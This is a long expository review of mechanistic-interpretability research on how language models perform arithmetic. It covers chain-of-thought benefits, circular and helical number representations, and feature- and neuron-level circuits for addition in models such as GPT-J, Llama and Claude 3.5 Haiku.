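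GPT-4o was also tested on parity, with 100 examples in the prompt. When only four of the ten bits counted, it got 54% right with examples that showed just questions and answers, and 94% with examples that included an intermediate line picking out the relevant bits. When all ten bits counted, this line just copied the question, and accuracy was 50%, about the same as without it, so the improvement came from the line's content rather than from writing an extra line.

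### What the training data covers

The models in these results had examples of the whole task, but a language model may have few or none. In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) argue that written steps help because training data is mostly local, meaning that closely related things appear together and distantly related things rarely do. A page about France gives its capital, and a page about Paris describes the climate, but few pages describe the climate of France's capital in those words, so a model can answer a question about it more easily by first writing "Paris".

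In terms of probability, a model that has rarely seen A and C together can't estimate the chance of C given A directly. It can go through an intermediate B that it has seen with both:

P(C | A) = sum over all values of B of P(C | B) × P(B | A)

This holds if A adds no information about C once B is known. Prystawski and colleagues tested the idea with artificial networks of 100 binary variables, some of which influence others. They trained transformers on samples that showed only small neighbourhoods of a network and never showed certain pairs of variables together. The models estimated one variable of such a pair from the other much more accurately when they first wrote values for the variables in between.

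The advantage disappeared when the training samples showed nearly all the variables at once, or when the neighbourhoods grouped variables that had little influence on one another. Irrelevant intermediate variables didn't help. For pairs that the models had often seen together, direct answers were already almost perfect. Models that trained on local samples and used written steps needed less than a third of the training that direct prediction needed on complete samples.

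Arithmetic plausibly fits this pattern, since 7 × 8 = 56 must be far more common in ordinary text than any particular product of two ten-digit numbers. But local data can't explain the failure Bai and colleagues studied, because their model was trained on 80,800 complete questions with complete answers and still didn't learn the connection. A model can lack a direct solution because its training data had too few examples of the whole task, or because training got stuck despite plenty of them.

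Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) gave an earlier and more pessimistic explanation in *Faith and Fate*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication questions. The model was nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when it had learned to write out its working. Training it for far longer, at a cost of $50,000, made no difference.

To see what the model had learned, Dziri and colleagues drew each multiplication as a graph linking each intermediate result to the values it comes from. When the model answered correctly, larger parts of the graph tended to have appeared in its training data. The researchers concluded that models mostly match fragments of calculations they have seen rather than apply a general method. They also predicted which digits a model could get right without doing the full multiplication. The last digit of a product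 depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the first digit depends mainly on their first digits. The models did learn these shortcuts, which fits the order in which Bai and colleagues' models learned their digits.

It is fair to describe those models as matching fragments, but the evidence is correlational. It doesn't establish the general limit on transformers that Dziri and colleagues suggested might exist. Since then, small transformers with suitable position labels have learned to add and multiply numbers much longer than any in their training data.

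### Small models in training, large models at a prompt

The evidence for a training failure is strong in small models, where researchers can raise accuracy from 1% to 99% or 100% by changing the training but not the architecture. Adding "Let's think step by step" to a question doesn't change a large pretrained model's parameters, so the explanation has to lie in what the model learned earlier.

Prystawski and colleagues' account applies most directly to this case. They consider it most relevant to prompts without worked examples, because their models also had to produce their own intermediate steps. However, their networks of binary variables are much simpler than language. Yang and colleagues did test pretrained models, but on finding a hidden rule from examples. GPT-4o doesn't have to work out what multiplication means, so Yang and colleagues' result better explains why a prompt can teach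 an unfamiliar procedure than why writing out the steps helps with a familiar one.

Large models have also become much better at the task that small models failed to learn. Qwen3.5-397B gets most products of two four-digit numbers right without writing any working, so its training evidently overcame whatever stops a two-layer model, at least for numbers of this length. Training on many written solutions might have an effect similar to implicit chain of thought, but none of these experiments tests that. They also don't show whether a large model stores pairs of digits and collects them later, because Bai and colleagues looked only inside models with two layers. To find out why a large model can answer some products directly and not others, researchers would have to vary its training data as they do with small models, which is far more expensive.

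## How does a model represent numbers inside a single step?

When a model writes 13 after `7+6+0=` in a scratchpad, the text doesn't show how it got the sum. To find out, researchers study how the residual stream encodes the numbers. A probe can show that information is present there, but only an intervention can show that the model uses it.

The case they understand best is far simpler than a language model.

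### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model first memorised these pairs, and got the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the data. The researchers then worked out from the model's parameters how it did the addition.

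The model represents each number as an angle, like an hour on a clock face. In arithmetic modulo 12, 8 + 6 = 2, because six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Each hour is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Adding these angles gives 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, the angle for 2.

A network can store an angle as the position of a point on a circle, given by its cosine and sine. To add two angles in this form, it can use two identities from trigonometry:

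cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B

The cosines of 240° and 180° are −0.5 and −1, and their sines are −0.87 and 0. The first identity gives a cosine of 0.5 and the second gives a sine of 0.87, which are the coordinates of the point at 60°.

The model then has to score every possible answer. If C is the angle of a candidate answer, the score is

cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) × cos C + sin(A + B) × sin C

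The score is largest when the candidate C matches the sum. For a given candidate, cos C and sin C are fixed, so the output layer can store them as weights and compute the score just by multiplying by these weights and adding the results.

On a single circle the right answer scores 1, but its neighbours score 0.87, which is uncomfortably close. The model therefore uses several circles on which the numbers advance at different speeds. Suppose that a second circle moves 150° per number instead of 30°. For 8 + 6 modulo 12, the scores are:

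| Candidate answer | 30° per number | 150° per number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 4 or 12 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 or 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The highest-scoring wrong answer now has half the score of the right answer, and more circles would widen the gap. Nanda and colleagues' model uses five circles.

There is good evidence that the model depends on these circles. Removing any one of the five speeds from the output scores made the model clearly worse, while removing everything except the five speeds reduced its loss by 70%. The vectors for the input numbers also contained a sixth speed, which later parts of the network hardly used. A probe might well have found this sixth speed, although it seems not to affect the answer.

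### The same circles with another algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this method the Clock and found that some networks use a different one. They trained models to add modulo 59. A standard one-layer transformer learned the Clock. A version with constant attention weights also placed the numbers on circles, but combined them using the other method, the Pizza algorithm.

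The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7 o'clock, and so does the midpoint of 9 and 5. The midpoint of 12 and 2 lies in the opposite direction, towards 1 o'clock. All three pairs sum to 2 modulo 12, and all three midpoints are on the same line through the centre, so the model can get the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on. An operation like taking an absolute value is enough for this, and MLP layers can do that easily, whereas the Clock algorithm requires multiplying one input by the other.

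The method has trouble with numbers directly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is always the centre. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, though their sums differ. Again, several circles help, because numbers that are opposite each other on one are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the model to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% with three.

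The representation therefore doesn't determine the algorithm. Both networks represented numbers on circles, and telling them apart required analyzing their outputs. The Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the second network's scores on each circle, and the Clock formula for only 75%. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the various methods are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm.

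Models can also use circles to multiply. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that transformers trained to multiply modulo a prime turn the problem into addition. Modulo 7, every number except 0 is a power of 3, so one can multiply by adding exponents. For example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁶, which is 1 modulo 7. Earlier researchers thought the method was less orderly because they looked for circles with the numbers in their usual order.

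### Size and remainder in language models

Ordinary sums don't wrap round like a clock, so a language model also needs to represent how large a number is. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, on sums of two numbers up to 260, and it answered 99.7% of new ones correctly. They found that the model works on size and remainder separately.

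Their analysis splits a number's representation into *Fourier features*, components that repeat with a fixed period. A component with period 2 has one value for even numbers and another for odd ones. A component with period 10 depends only on the last digit. Components with very long periods change slowly from one number to the next, so they roughly indicate the number's size.

In one of their examples, 15 + 93 = 108, the slow components raise the scores of all numbers near 108. A component with period 2 raises the scores of even numbers, one with period 5 raises those of 103, 108 and 113, and one with period 10 raises those of 98, 108 and 118. Only 108 gets a high score from all of these components. The slow components don't have to be exact, since the fast ones can separate numbers that are close together.

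To test whether the model uses both, Zhou and colleagues removed either the slow components or the fast ones (those with a period of about 10 or less) from the outputs of its layers.

| Components removed | From attention only | From MLP only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Removing the low-frequency components from the MLP layers typically made the model wrong by 10, 50 or 100, though it still got the last digit right. When the high-frequency components were removed from the attention layers, its answers were off by less than 6. One would expect these errors if the model computes size and remainder separately and needs both.

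The periodic components come from pretraining on ordinary text. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL on addition from scratch, the components didn't appear and the model's answers were often off by one. GPT-2 Small got 54% of sums right after training from scratch. It reached 100% when the researchers gave it the pretrained vectors for its number tokens and trained everything else from random values.

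However, periodic patterns are easy to find and don't always mean that a number's last digit can be recovered from a model's vectors. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model examined, and the same peaks in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. An LSTM, an older kind of network, had a stronger peak at period 10 than a transformer trained on the same text. Yet a probe could recover the last digit fairly well from the transformer's vectors, and no better than chance from the LSTM's.

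A peak reflects only averages. If the average vector for even numbers differs from the average for odd numbers, there is a peak at period 2. But if the vectors for even numbers differ from one another far more than the two averages do, the groups overlap and a probe can't separate them. Fu et al. proved that a peak is necessary but not sufficient for a linear probe to work. They criticise Nanda et al. and Zhou et al. for relying on peaks. This seems only partly fair, since both teams also removed the corresponding components and saw the answers get worse.

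### A helix, or a circle for each digit

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied three models that had no extra training in arithmetic: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, each with 6 to 8 billion parameters. Each problem added two numbers from 0 to 99, so that every number was a single token.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" describes a number's vector with nine quantities. One is the number itself, which increases along a straight line. The other eight are the cosine and sine of its angle on each of four circles, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. A point that goes round a circle while moving along a line traces a helix, so the paper calls the arrangement a generalised helix. The number 37, for example, is 37 steps along the line, and its positions on the four circles are 1, 2, 7 and 37.

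To find out whether GPT-J uses the helix, they gave it a sum with one number changed, which lowered the score of the original answer. They then replaced the vector of the changed number with a helix for the original number and measured how much the score recovered:

| What they put in place of the changed number's vector | Recovery in the original answer's score |
|---|---|
| The original number's full vector | 8.34 |
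| The helix | 7.21 |
| The nine directions in which the vectors vary most | 6.13 |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix reproduced most of the effect of the full vector, which has 4,096 entries. Deleting the helix from the vector also harmed the model's performance about as much as deleting the whole vector. This is strong evidence that GPT-J uses the helix to add. The helix worked less well for dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving equations such as *x* − 37 = 0, where the nine directions of greatest variation worked better. The vectors probably contain other information that these tasks need.

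Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models add by the Clock method. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the helices of both numbers to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 then build the helix of the sum, and MLP layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the possible answers. The interventions show that the model uses the sum's helix, although the researchers couldn't isolate the trigonometry that would produce it.

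Levy and Geva (2024) reached a different description in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* by studying models' mistakes. When Llama 3 8B gets a sum like 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833 wrong, it is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. When it added four to eight numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had just one wrong digit, often not the last. If a model stored only a number's approximate size, its wrong answers would mostly be close to the correct sum.

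They therefore trained a separate probe for each digit, with the ten possible values arranged on a circle. Together, the probes recovered every digit of a number in 91% of cases for Llama 3 8B and 92% for Mistral 7B. Probes for digits in most other bases rarely got above 20%, and a probe that used a single circle for the whole number, up to 2,000, was right less than 1% of the time. The Llama result is more surprising because each number up to 999 enters the model as a single token, not as separate digits.

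The probes show that the digits are present. To test whether Llama uses them, Levy and Geva gave it problems such as 375 + 0 and moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should add 5 to that digit modulo 10. Moving the 7, for example, should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number 10% to 15% of the time, depending on the digit, and the result was close to it in about half of cases. An intervention that treated numbers as points on a line succeeded less than 1% of the time. So the digit circles influence the answer, but something else must influence it too.

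The helix and the digit circles overlap a good deal. The circle for the units digit is the circle with period 10. Numbers move smoothly around the circle with period 100, while on a circle for the tens digit they would jump at 10, 20 and so on, but the two circles are hard to tell apart. On the smooth circle, 30 is at 108° and 39 is at 140°. Turning the whole circle back by 16° puts every number closer to the position of its own tens digit than to that of any other. A probe for the tens digit could therefore succeed even if the model had only the smooth circle.

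The extra circles might also explain why Levy and Geva's interventions often failed, though neither experiment tested this. Adding 5 to the units digit switches a number between odd and even. If the interventions moved the point on the circle with period 10 but not the one on the circle with period 2, the model would have conflicting information about the last digit.

All these descriptions include a period of 10, and they disagree mainly about how the model represents the larger parts of a number. Kantamneni and Tegmark only used numbers up to 99, so their results don't settle how a model represents hundreds.

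### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by turning August into 8, computing 8 + 6 = 14, and then converting 14 into February, all in one forward pass. Language models place the 12 months on a circle, but Llama does not find the answer by going half-way round it.

The researchers first looked for where the model combines the month with the number of months to add. At the last position of the question, just before the MLP of layer 18, they could change either input separately and get the answer that the change implied. Just after the MLP, they could no longer do this reliably, but they could change the result. The same was true of questions about weekdays and hours. A circle of months appeared at that position only several layers later.

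If the model has a plain 14 at this point, we should be able to replace it with the 14 from an ordinary sum. Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the model's state from `6+8=` into a question about months, and the model answered "February", which is the 14th month counting from January. Such transfers worked at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, they worked about as often as the model normally gets such questions right.

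Copying in the other direction, from "six months after August" into a sum, made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114, in more than 60% of cases, and never a month. Questions whose answer was March produced 3 or 15, depending on the sum, so the model had not yet reduced the number modulo 12. When the model answered the month question incorrectly, as with twenty months after October, copying still produced the correct sum 63% of the time. Many of these mistakes therefore come from converting the number to a month after the addition.

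The sum is on circles with periods such as 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers and have nothing to do with months. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an account of the study by the company where some of the researchers work, describes each circle as having its own small addition problem:

| Period | 6 | 8 | Their sum on this circle | Numbers that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
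| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | All even numbers |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4, 9, 14, 19 and so on |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 4, 14, 24 and so on |
| 100 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 14, 114 and so on |

The circle with period 100 would be enough by itself if the model could read it exactly. But numbers like 13, 14 and 15 are very close together on it, and the circles with shorter periods separate them.

Much of this addition takes place in 28 of layer 18's more than 14,000 *neurons*, the individual units of an MLP layer. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by how active the neuron is. These 28 neurons fall into groups by period. Those with period 5, for instance, together produce a vector that points to the sum's position on the circle with period 5.

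Switching off these 28 neurons reduced Llama's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the others in the layer's MLP reduced it only to 86%, mostly because of errors on sums of two large numbers. Two of the 28 neurons deal with whether the sum is odd or even. With those two switched off, the model shifted probability from the right month to the months next to it.

Each neuron in Llama's MLP layers multiplies two separate readings of the vector. On questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons had one reading that depended on the starting point and another that depended on the amount to add. The Clock method needs products of this kind to add angles. But in ordinary sums, both readings depended on both numbers, so the neurons don't simply compute the angle-addition identities one term at a time.

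Feucht and colleagues also trained probes on ordinary sums to find the circles, then directly moved the points on them while the model answered questions about months. Changing the sum behind "four months after March" from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June, and across many questions the answers did shift in this way. But they had to enlarge the circles to ten times their normal size for this to work. They take this as a sign that other parts of the model also influence the answer, and Goodfire calls the account incomplete in its article for the same reason.

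The interventions make a good case that Llama uses this mechanism, but the study covers only one model and questions that involve adding, and it doesn't explain how 14 becomes February. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) had found that probes could read the sum by about layer 19 in the closely related Llama 3 8B Instruct. The two studies agree on where the sum appears, but Yan used no interventions, so the probe results are evidence only that the information is there.

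### One adder for several kinds of input

In a chain of thought, the numbers to add often appear earlier in the text. Exoo, Bietti and Sous studied a small version of this problem in *Assign and Add* (2026). They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences such as c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19 = ?, with sums taken modulo 59. The model has to find the 17 before it can give the answer, 36.

Attention fetches the value, and the MLP then adds. Just before the MLP, the model's vector was nearly the same whether the sum contained a number or a letter standing for that number. Exoo and colleagues also took the components that add out of the model and gave them pairs of numbers directly, and they got 99.94% of the sums right. This is stronger evidence than a probe could give, because it shows that these components can do the addition on their own.

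Because the model adds the same way wherever the numbers come from, it could also handle combinations it had never seen. It got 99.6% right when letters appeared in a new position in the sum, and 99.4% right when the training data had never contained that pair of numbers in any form. A language model that reads back its own intermediate results could likewise handle new combinations. Llama uses one mechanism for sums and months, which suggests that large models reuse their arithmetic. But Exoo and colleagues tested only the small model.

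### Does a better representation give better answers?

If models calculate with circles, a distorted circle might cause a wrong answer. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, looked for this link in the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 families. All three families represented numbers with much the same periodic structure. The 63 strongest frequencies in the number-token vectors were identical across eight models, and a probe trained on one layer of a model usually worked on its other layers, except the first and last.

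The pattern may not hold for every model. Štefánik and colleagues did not test models above 30 billion parameters, and *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) had found an exception in the largest OLMo 2 model, which has 32 billion.

When a number was too long for one token, a probe could recover its second-to-last token from the vector at its last token with 99% accuracy. Accuracy dropped quickly for numbers of more than three tokens, or nine digits. So the models hold only a few groups of digits in one vector, at least in a form these probes can decode. That would make very long numbers hard to handle in a single step.

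Probes could read the correct result from Llama 3.2 3B much more often when the model went on to answer correctly. This is only a correlation, and a hard problem could cause both a poor representation and a wrong answer. In one test, the model got only 5.9% of divisions right, but a probe at some layer could find the right answer for 94.4% of those it got wrong. Either the model represented the answer but didn't use it, or the probe was doing part of the division itself.

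To test for a causal link, Štefánik and colleagues took problems that models had got wrong and pushed the internal state towards the periodic pattern for the right answer. This corrected up to 30% of the errors in multiplication and up to 42% of those in division. They conclude that the pattern's precision determines the model's accuracy, but the experiment shows only that a model can use the pattern when someone supplies it. The researchers had to know the right answer to choose the pattern, so they corrected the content of the representation as well as its precision. They also reported the results for whichever strength of intervention worked best. A direct test would make the pattern more precise without moving it towards a particular answer.

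## How does a model combine two numbers into an answer within one step?

In "What is the sum of 25 and 7?", the two numbers are at different token positions, and the model has to produce the answer at the last position. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, looked for the parts of GPT-J that bring the numbers together and the parts that add them. They ran the model on two questions with different numbers, copied the output of one component at a time from the first run into the second, and measured how far the second answer shifted towards the first.

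The components that mattered most were the first MLP layer at the positions of the numbers, and the attention in layers 11 to 18 and the MLP layers around layer 20, both at the last position. Stolfo and colleagues then used pairs of questions with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. The attention layers had much the same effect as before, but the effect of the later MLP layers fell sharply. So attention carries the numbers to the last position, and the MLP layers there produce the answer.

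GPT-J answered fewer than 10% of three-number questions correctly. In the smaller Pythia 2.8B, the later MLP layers began to matter for these questions only after extra training had raised its accuracy to about 40%.

### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Two papers that Anthropic published in March 2025 trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, computes 36 + 59. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network to reproduce the output of Haiku's MLP layers using 30 million artificial units, of which only a few hundred are active at any token. These units, called *features*, usually respond to something a person can recognise. The researchers replaced the MLP layers with the features, kept Haiku's own attention patterns, and added a correction wherever the replacement's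 output differed from the original. This let them calculate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer. They then dropped the minor contributions and grouped similar features by hand to produce a diagram of the calculation. Because the diagram describes an inexact copy of Haiku, they tested it by changing the same features in Haiku itself.

To find out what the features at the equals sign respond to, researchers gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's activity on a grid of the two numbers. A feature for numbers ending in 9 appears as evenly spaced stripes, and a feature for sums near 92 as a diagonal band.

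The diagram for 36 + 59 has one path for the last digit and others for the size of the sum:

| Stage | Last digit | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| One of the numbers | Add a number ending in 9 | Add a number near 57 |
| Both numbers | A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 | A number near 36 plus a number near 60 |
| The sum | Ends in 5 | Is near 92 |

The labels 57, 60 and 92 are approximate because each of these features is active over a range of numbers. Another path, not in the table, tracks the size somewhat more precisely.

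The two paths combine in features for sums whose last two digits are 95, and these features raise the score of the answer. As with size and remainder in GPT-2 XL, the size can be approximate because the other path separates nearby numbers. Here, 95 is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. People learn a different method at school, and Haiku described that one when the researchers asked how it had found the answer.

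### Why there is a lookup stage

Ameisen and colleagues call the features in the middle row *lookup-table features* because each one stands for a particular pairing of inputs, like an entry in an addition table. A single ordinary unit can't pick out every pair that has the right sum.

Such a unit receives a contribution from each number, adds the two, and becomes active if the total exceeds a threshold. If u(x) is the contribution of the first number, v(y) that of the second and t the threshold, the unit is active whenever

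s(x, y) = u(x) + v(y) − t

is greater than 0. Suppose we want a unit that detects a sum of 5. It has to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. But

s(1, 4) + s(2, 3) = s(1, 3) + s(2, 4)

because both sides contain u(1), u(2), v(3) and v(4), with t subtracted twice. If both terms on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be positive too. The unit therefore also responds to 1 + 3 or to 2 + 4, neither of which is 5.

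A unit for a single pair avoids this problem. If a 6 at the end of the first number and a 9 at the end of the second each contribute 1, and the threshold is 1.5, then only the two together activate the unit. A later unit can combine the outputs for 6 and 9, 7 and 8, and every other pair whose sum ends in 5.

The argument doesn't apply to every transformer. The neurons in Llama's MLP layers multiply two readings of the vector, and a product can detect a particular sum directly. If s is now the sum of the two numbers, (s − 4.5) × (5.5 − s) is positive when s is 5 and negative for every other whole number. A Llama model may therefore need a lookup stage less. Ameisen and colleagues attribute Haiku's lookup features to the design of both the model and the imitation. The imitation would probably need these features even if Haiku didn't, so the diagram alone is weak evidence that Haiku has them.

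### Changing the features

The tests in Haiku itself are better evidence. Ameisen and colleagues took one group of features at a time and reversed the sign of its activity:

| Features reversed | Effect |
|---|---|
| 36 ends in 6 | Haiku answers 98 |
| 59 ends in 9 | Haiku answers 91 |
| Approximate size of either number | The size path weakens, and the last-digit path stays intact |
| A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 | Probability spreads over a range of 5 |
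| The last two digits are 95 | Probability spreads over a wider range |

Adding the remaining digit to itself does not explain both of Haiku's answers. With the 6 removed, it could explain 98, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. But with the 9 removed, it should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, and Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such coincidences. Reversing a feature also disturbs the model more than switching it off would, so there is no strong reason to expect the result to match a simple sum.

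In both cases, though, the tens digit stayed 9 while the last digit changed. Reversing the features for 6 also weakened every later feature on the last-digit path but left most of the size path unchanged. These results support the claim that Haiku computes the last digit and the size separately.

Ameisen and colleagues also looked at the connections between features across all 10,000 sums and found the same kinds of features linked in the same way. Almost none of these features represented the complete answer until the very last layers.

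### The same addition in tables and citations

The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that contains no plus sign. The second Anthropic paper, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gives three examples:

| Text | What comes next | The addition |
|---|---|---|
| A table of astronomical measurements | The minute when a period ends | 6 + 39 = 45 |
| A table of a company's costs | $35,820, after $26,880 in the row above | About 26 + 9 = 35, in thousands |
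| A citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* | The year of publication | 1959 + 36 = 1995 |

The citation gives only one of the two numbers to be added, the volume number. The first volume of *Polymer* appeared in 1960, so the year of any volume is 1959 plus the volume number, and Haiku has to supply the 1959 from what it learned about the journal in training. The diagram for this prediction contains five features that also appear in ordinary sums, along with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0.

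When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, Haiku changed the year from 1995 to 1998, as the labels predict. This swap is a cleaner test than the reversals because it inserts a feature that is active in ordinary sums.

Haiku can therefore reuse the same machinery to add in different settings, much as Llama uses one mechanism for both sums and calculations with months. It is still unclear how Haiku identifies that a citation calls for addition, and which numbers to add.

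The result of an addition can also feed into another operation in the same forward pass. Haiku correctly completes `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==` with 27. In the diagram, features for 4 + 5 raise the score of 9 as the next token and also help activate features that use the 9 in the multiplication. Other features respond to the type of expression and favour the multiplication, so that Haiku doesn't simply write 9. Lindsey and colleagues call this diagram suggestive and report no interventions on it.

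### Many small rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had already found a similar mixture by looking at ordinary neurons. They studied Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J on the four basic operations, with numbers up to 300.

In Llama 3 8B, three attention heads are important for all four operations. One copies the first number to the last position, one copies the operator, and one copies the second number. Addition, subtraction and division each need six heads in total, while multiplication needs twenty.

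The MLP layers from layer 16 onwards then produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) are enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's performance on an operation. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation are specific to it.

Nikankin and colleagues plotted when these neurons were active and found that most followed simple rules, which they call *heuristics*. They counted a neuron as following a rule if the problems that activated it most overlapped by at least 60% with the problems that fit the rule. By this standard, 91% of the important neurons followed at least one rule.

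| Type of rule | Example of when a neuron is active |
|---|---|
| Range | The sum is between 240 and 270 |
| Remainder | The difference is divisible by 8 |
| Digit pattern | The tens digit of the sum is 6 |
| Equal inputs | Both numbers in a subtraction are the same, so the answer is 0 |
| Several results (division only) | The answer is 4, 5 or 7 |

Some neurons respond to a property of only one input, such as whether the first number leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. These neurons often don't raise the score of any particular answer, and seem instead to supply information to later layers.

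When a model computes 226 − 68 = 158, one neuron raises the scores of all answers between 150 and 180. Other neurons raise the scores of other sets of numbers that include 158. No single neuron identifies the answer, but more of them raise the score of 158 than the scores of other candidate answers.

Two experiments support this account. In the first, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons that follow a given rule. On problems where the rule applies, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. Other rules still favoured the right answer, so a complete collapse would have been surprising.

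In the second, for each problem they switched off neurons whose rules apply to it. This reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules don't apply. In Pythia 6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer this way reduced accuracy to almost zero.

Each active neuron adds to the scores of certain numbers, and the model answers with the number that has the highest total. Neurons can also raise the scores of different answers, and no separate mechanism is known to settle such conflicts. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. More neurons had applicable rules on the problems it got wrong, so a shortage of applicable rules doesn't seem to explain the errors. But the neurons' combined contribution to the right answer's score was slightly lower on those problems. A neuron may stay inactive even when its rule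 applies, or it may add little to the right answer's score. The comparison explains the errors only in part, because it doesn't show how much the neurons added to the scores of wrong answers.

Nikankin and colleagues also examined Pythia at earlier stages of training. It developed its rules gradually, whereas Nanda and colleagues' small model memorised its sums first. Pythia's accuracy depended on these rules from the earliest stage at which it could do arithmetic reasonably well.

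From this, they conclude that language models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than memorising sums or following an algorithm. But these tests don't seem able to separate heuristics from an algorithm so sharply, because some sets of rules together form an algorithm. For example, a complete set of rules for last digits, combined with a close enough estimate of the sum, would correctly add any two numbers in the range it covers.

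The rules are also partly another way to describe the number circles. A neuron that responds to one point on a circle with period 10 is active for every sum with a particular last digit. Ameisen and colleagues consider their features largely compatible with the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found, but some of these features, such as one for numbers that begin with 95, don't repeat at a fixed period.

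Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, checked whether Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has features like Haiku's. They studied the model's own neurons, so the patterns could not have come from an imitation of the model. For each of the ten possible last digits of a sum, they found a neuron whose contribution to the answer distinguished sums ending in that digit from other sums at least 90% of the time. Other neurons tracked the tens digit or whether the sum was even. All of these neurons track properties of the sum, so we can't tell from them whether Llama has lookup features for pairs of digits.

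### Symbols, words and code

Models often solve a problem in one format but fail at it in another. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on multiplication was 75% with symbols, 97% in Python code and 65% in word problems. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether three Llama models use different neurons for the three formats.

They ranked the neurons separately for each format and found that the most important ones overlapped considerably. They then replaced the activity of all other neurons from layer 16 onwards with its average. For addition and subtraction, 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer were enough to keep performance close to normal. When they replaced the activity of the shared neurons instead, performance fell rapidly, while doing the same to random neurons had little effect.

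Next, they took problems that the model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of the addition and subtraction failures and 80% to 85% of the multiplication failures. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from different activity in the same neurons. But these neurons were already helping to produce the right answer in the successful run, so copying their activity may have delivered that answer. The experiment is good evidence that the same neurons write the answer in every format, but weaker evidence about why they sometimes write the wrong one.

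The neurons' rules also varied more across formats than the set of neurons did. On average, 31% of the shared neurons in Llama 3 8B followed exactly the same types of rule in all three formats, and for addition 54% did. Most kept some of their rule types.

### Separate neurons for units, tens and hundreds

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) argue that the rules are parts of a more orderly system, in which different groups of neurons produce the units, tens and hundreds of the answer. They looked for neurons whose activity depends on the digits in one column. For example, a neuron in the units group has similar activity for 157 + 431 and 237 + 361, which both have 7 + 1 in the units.

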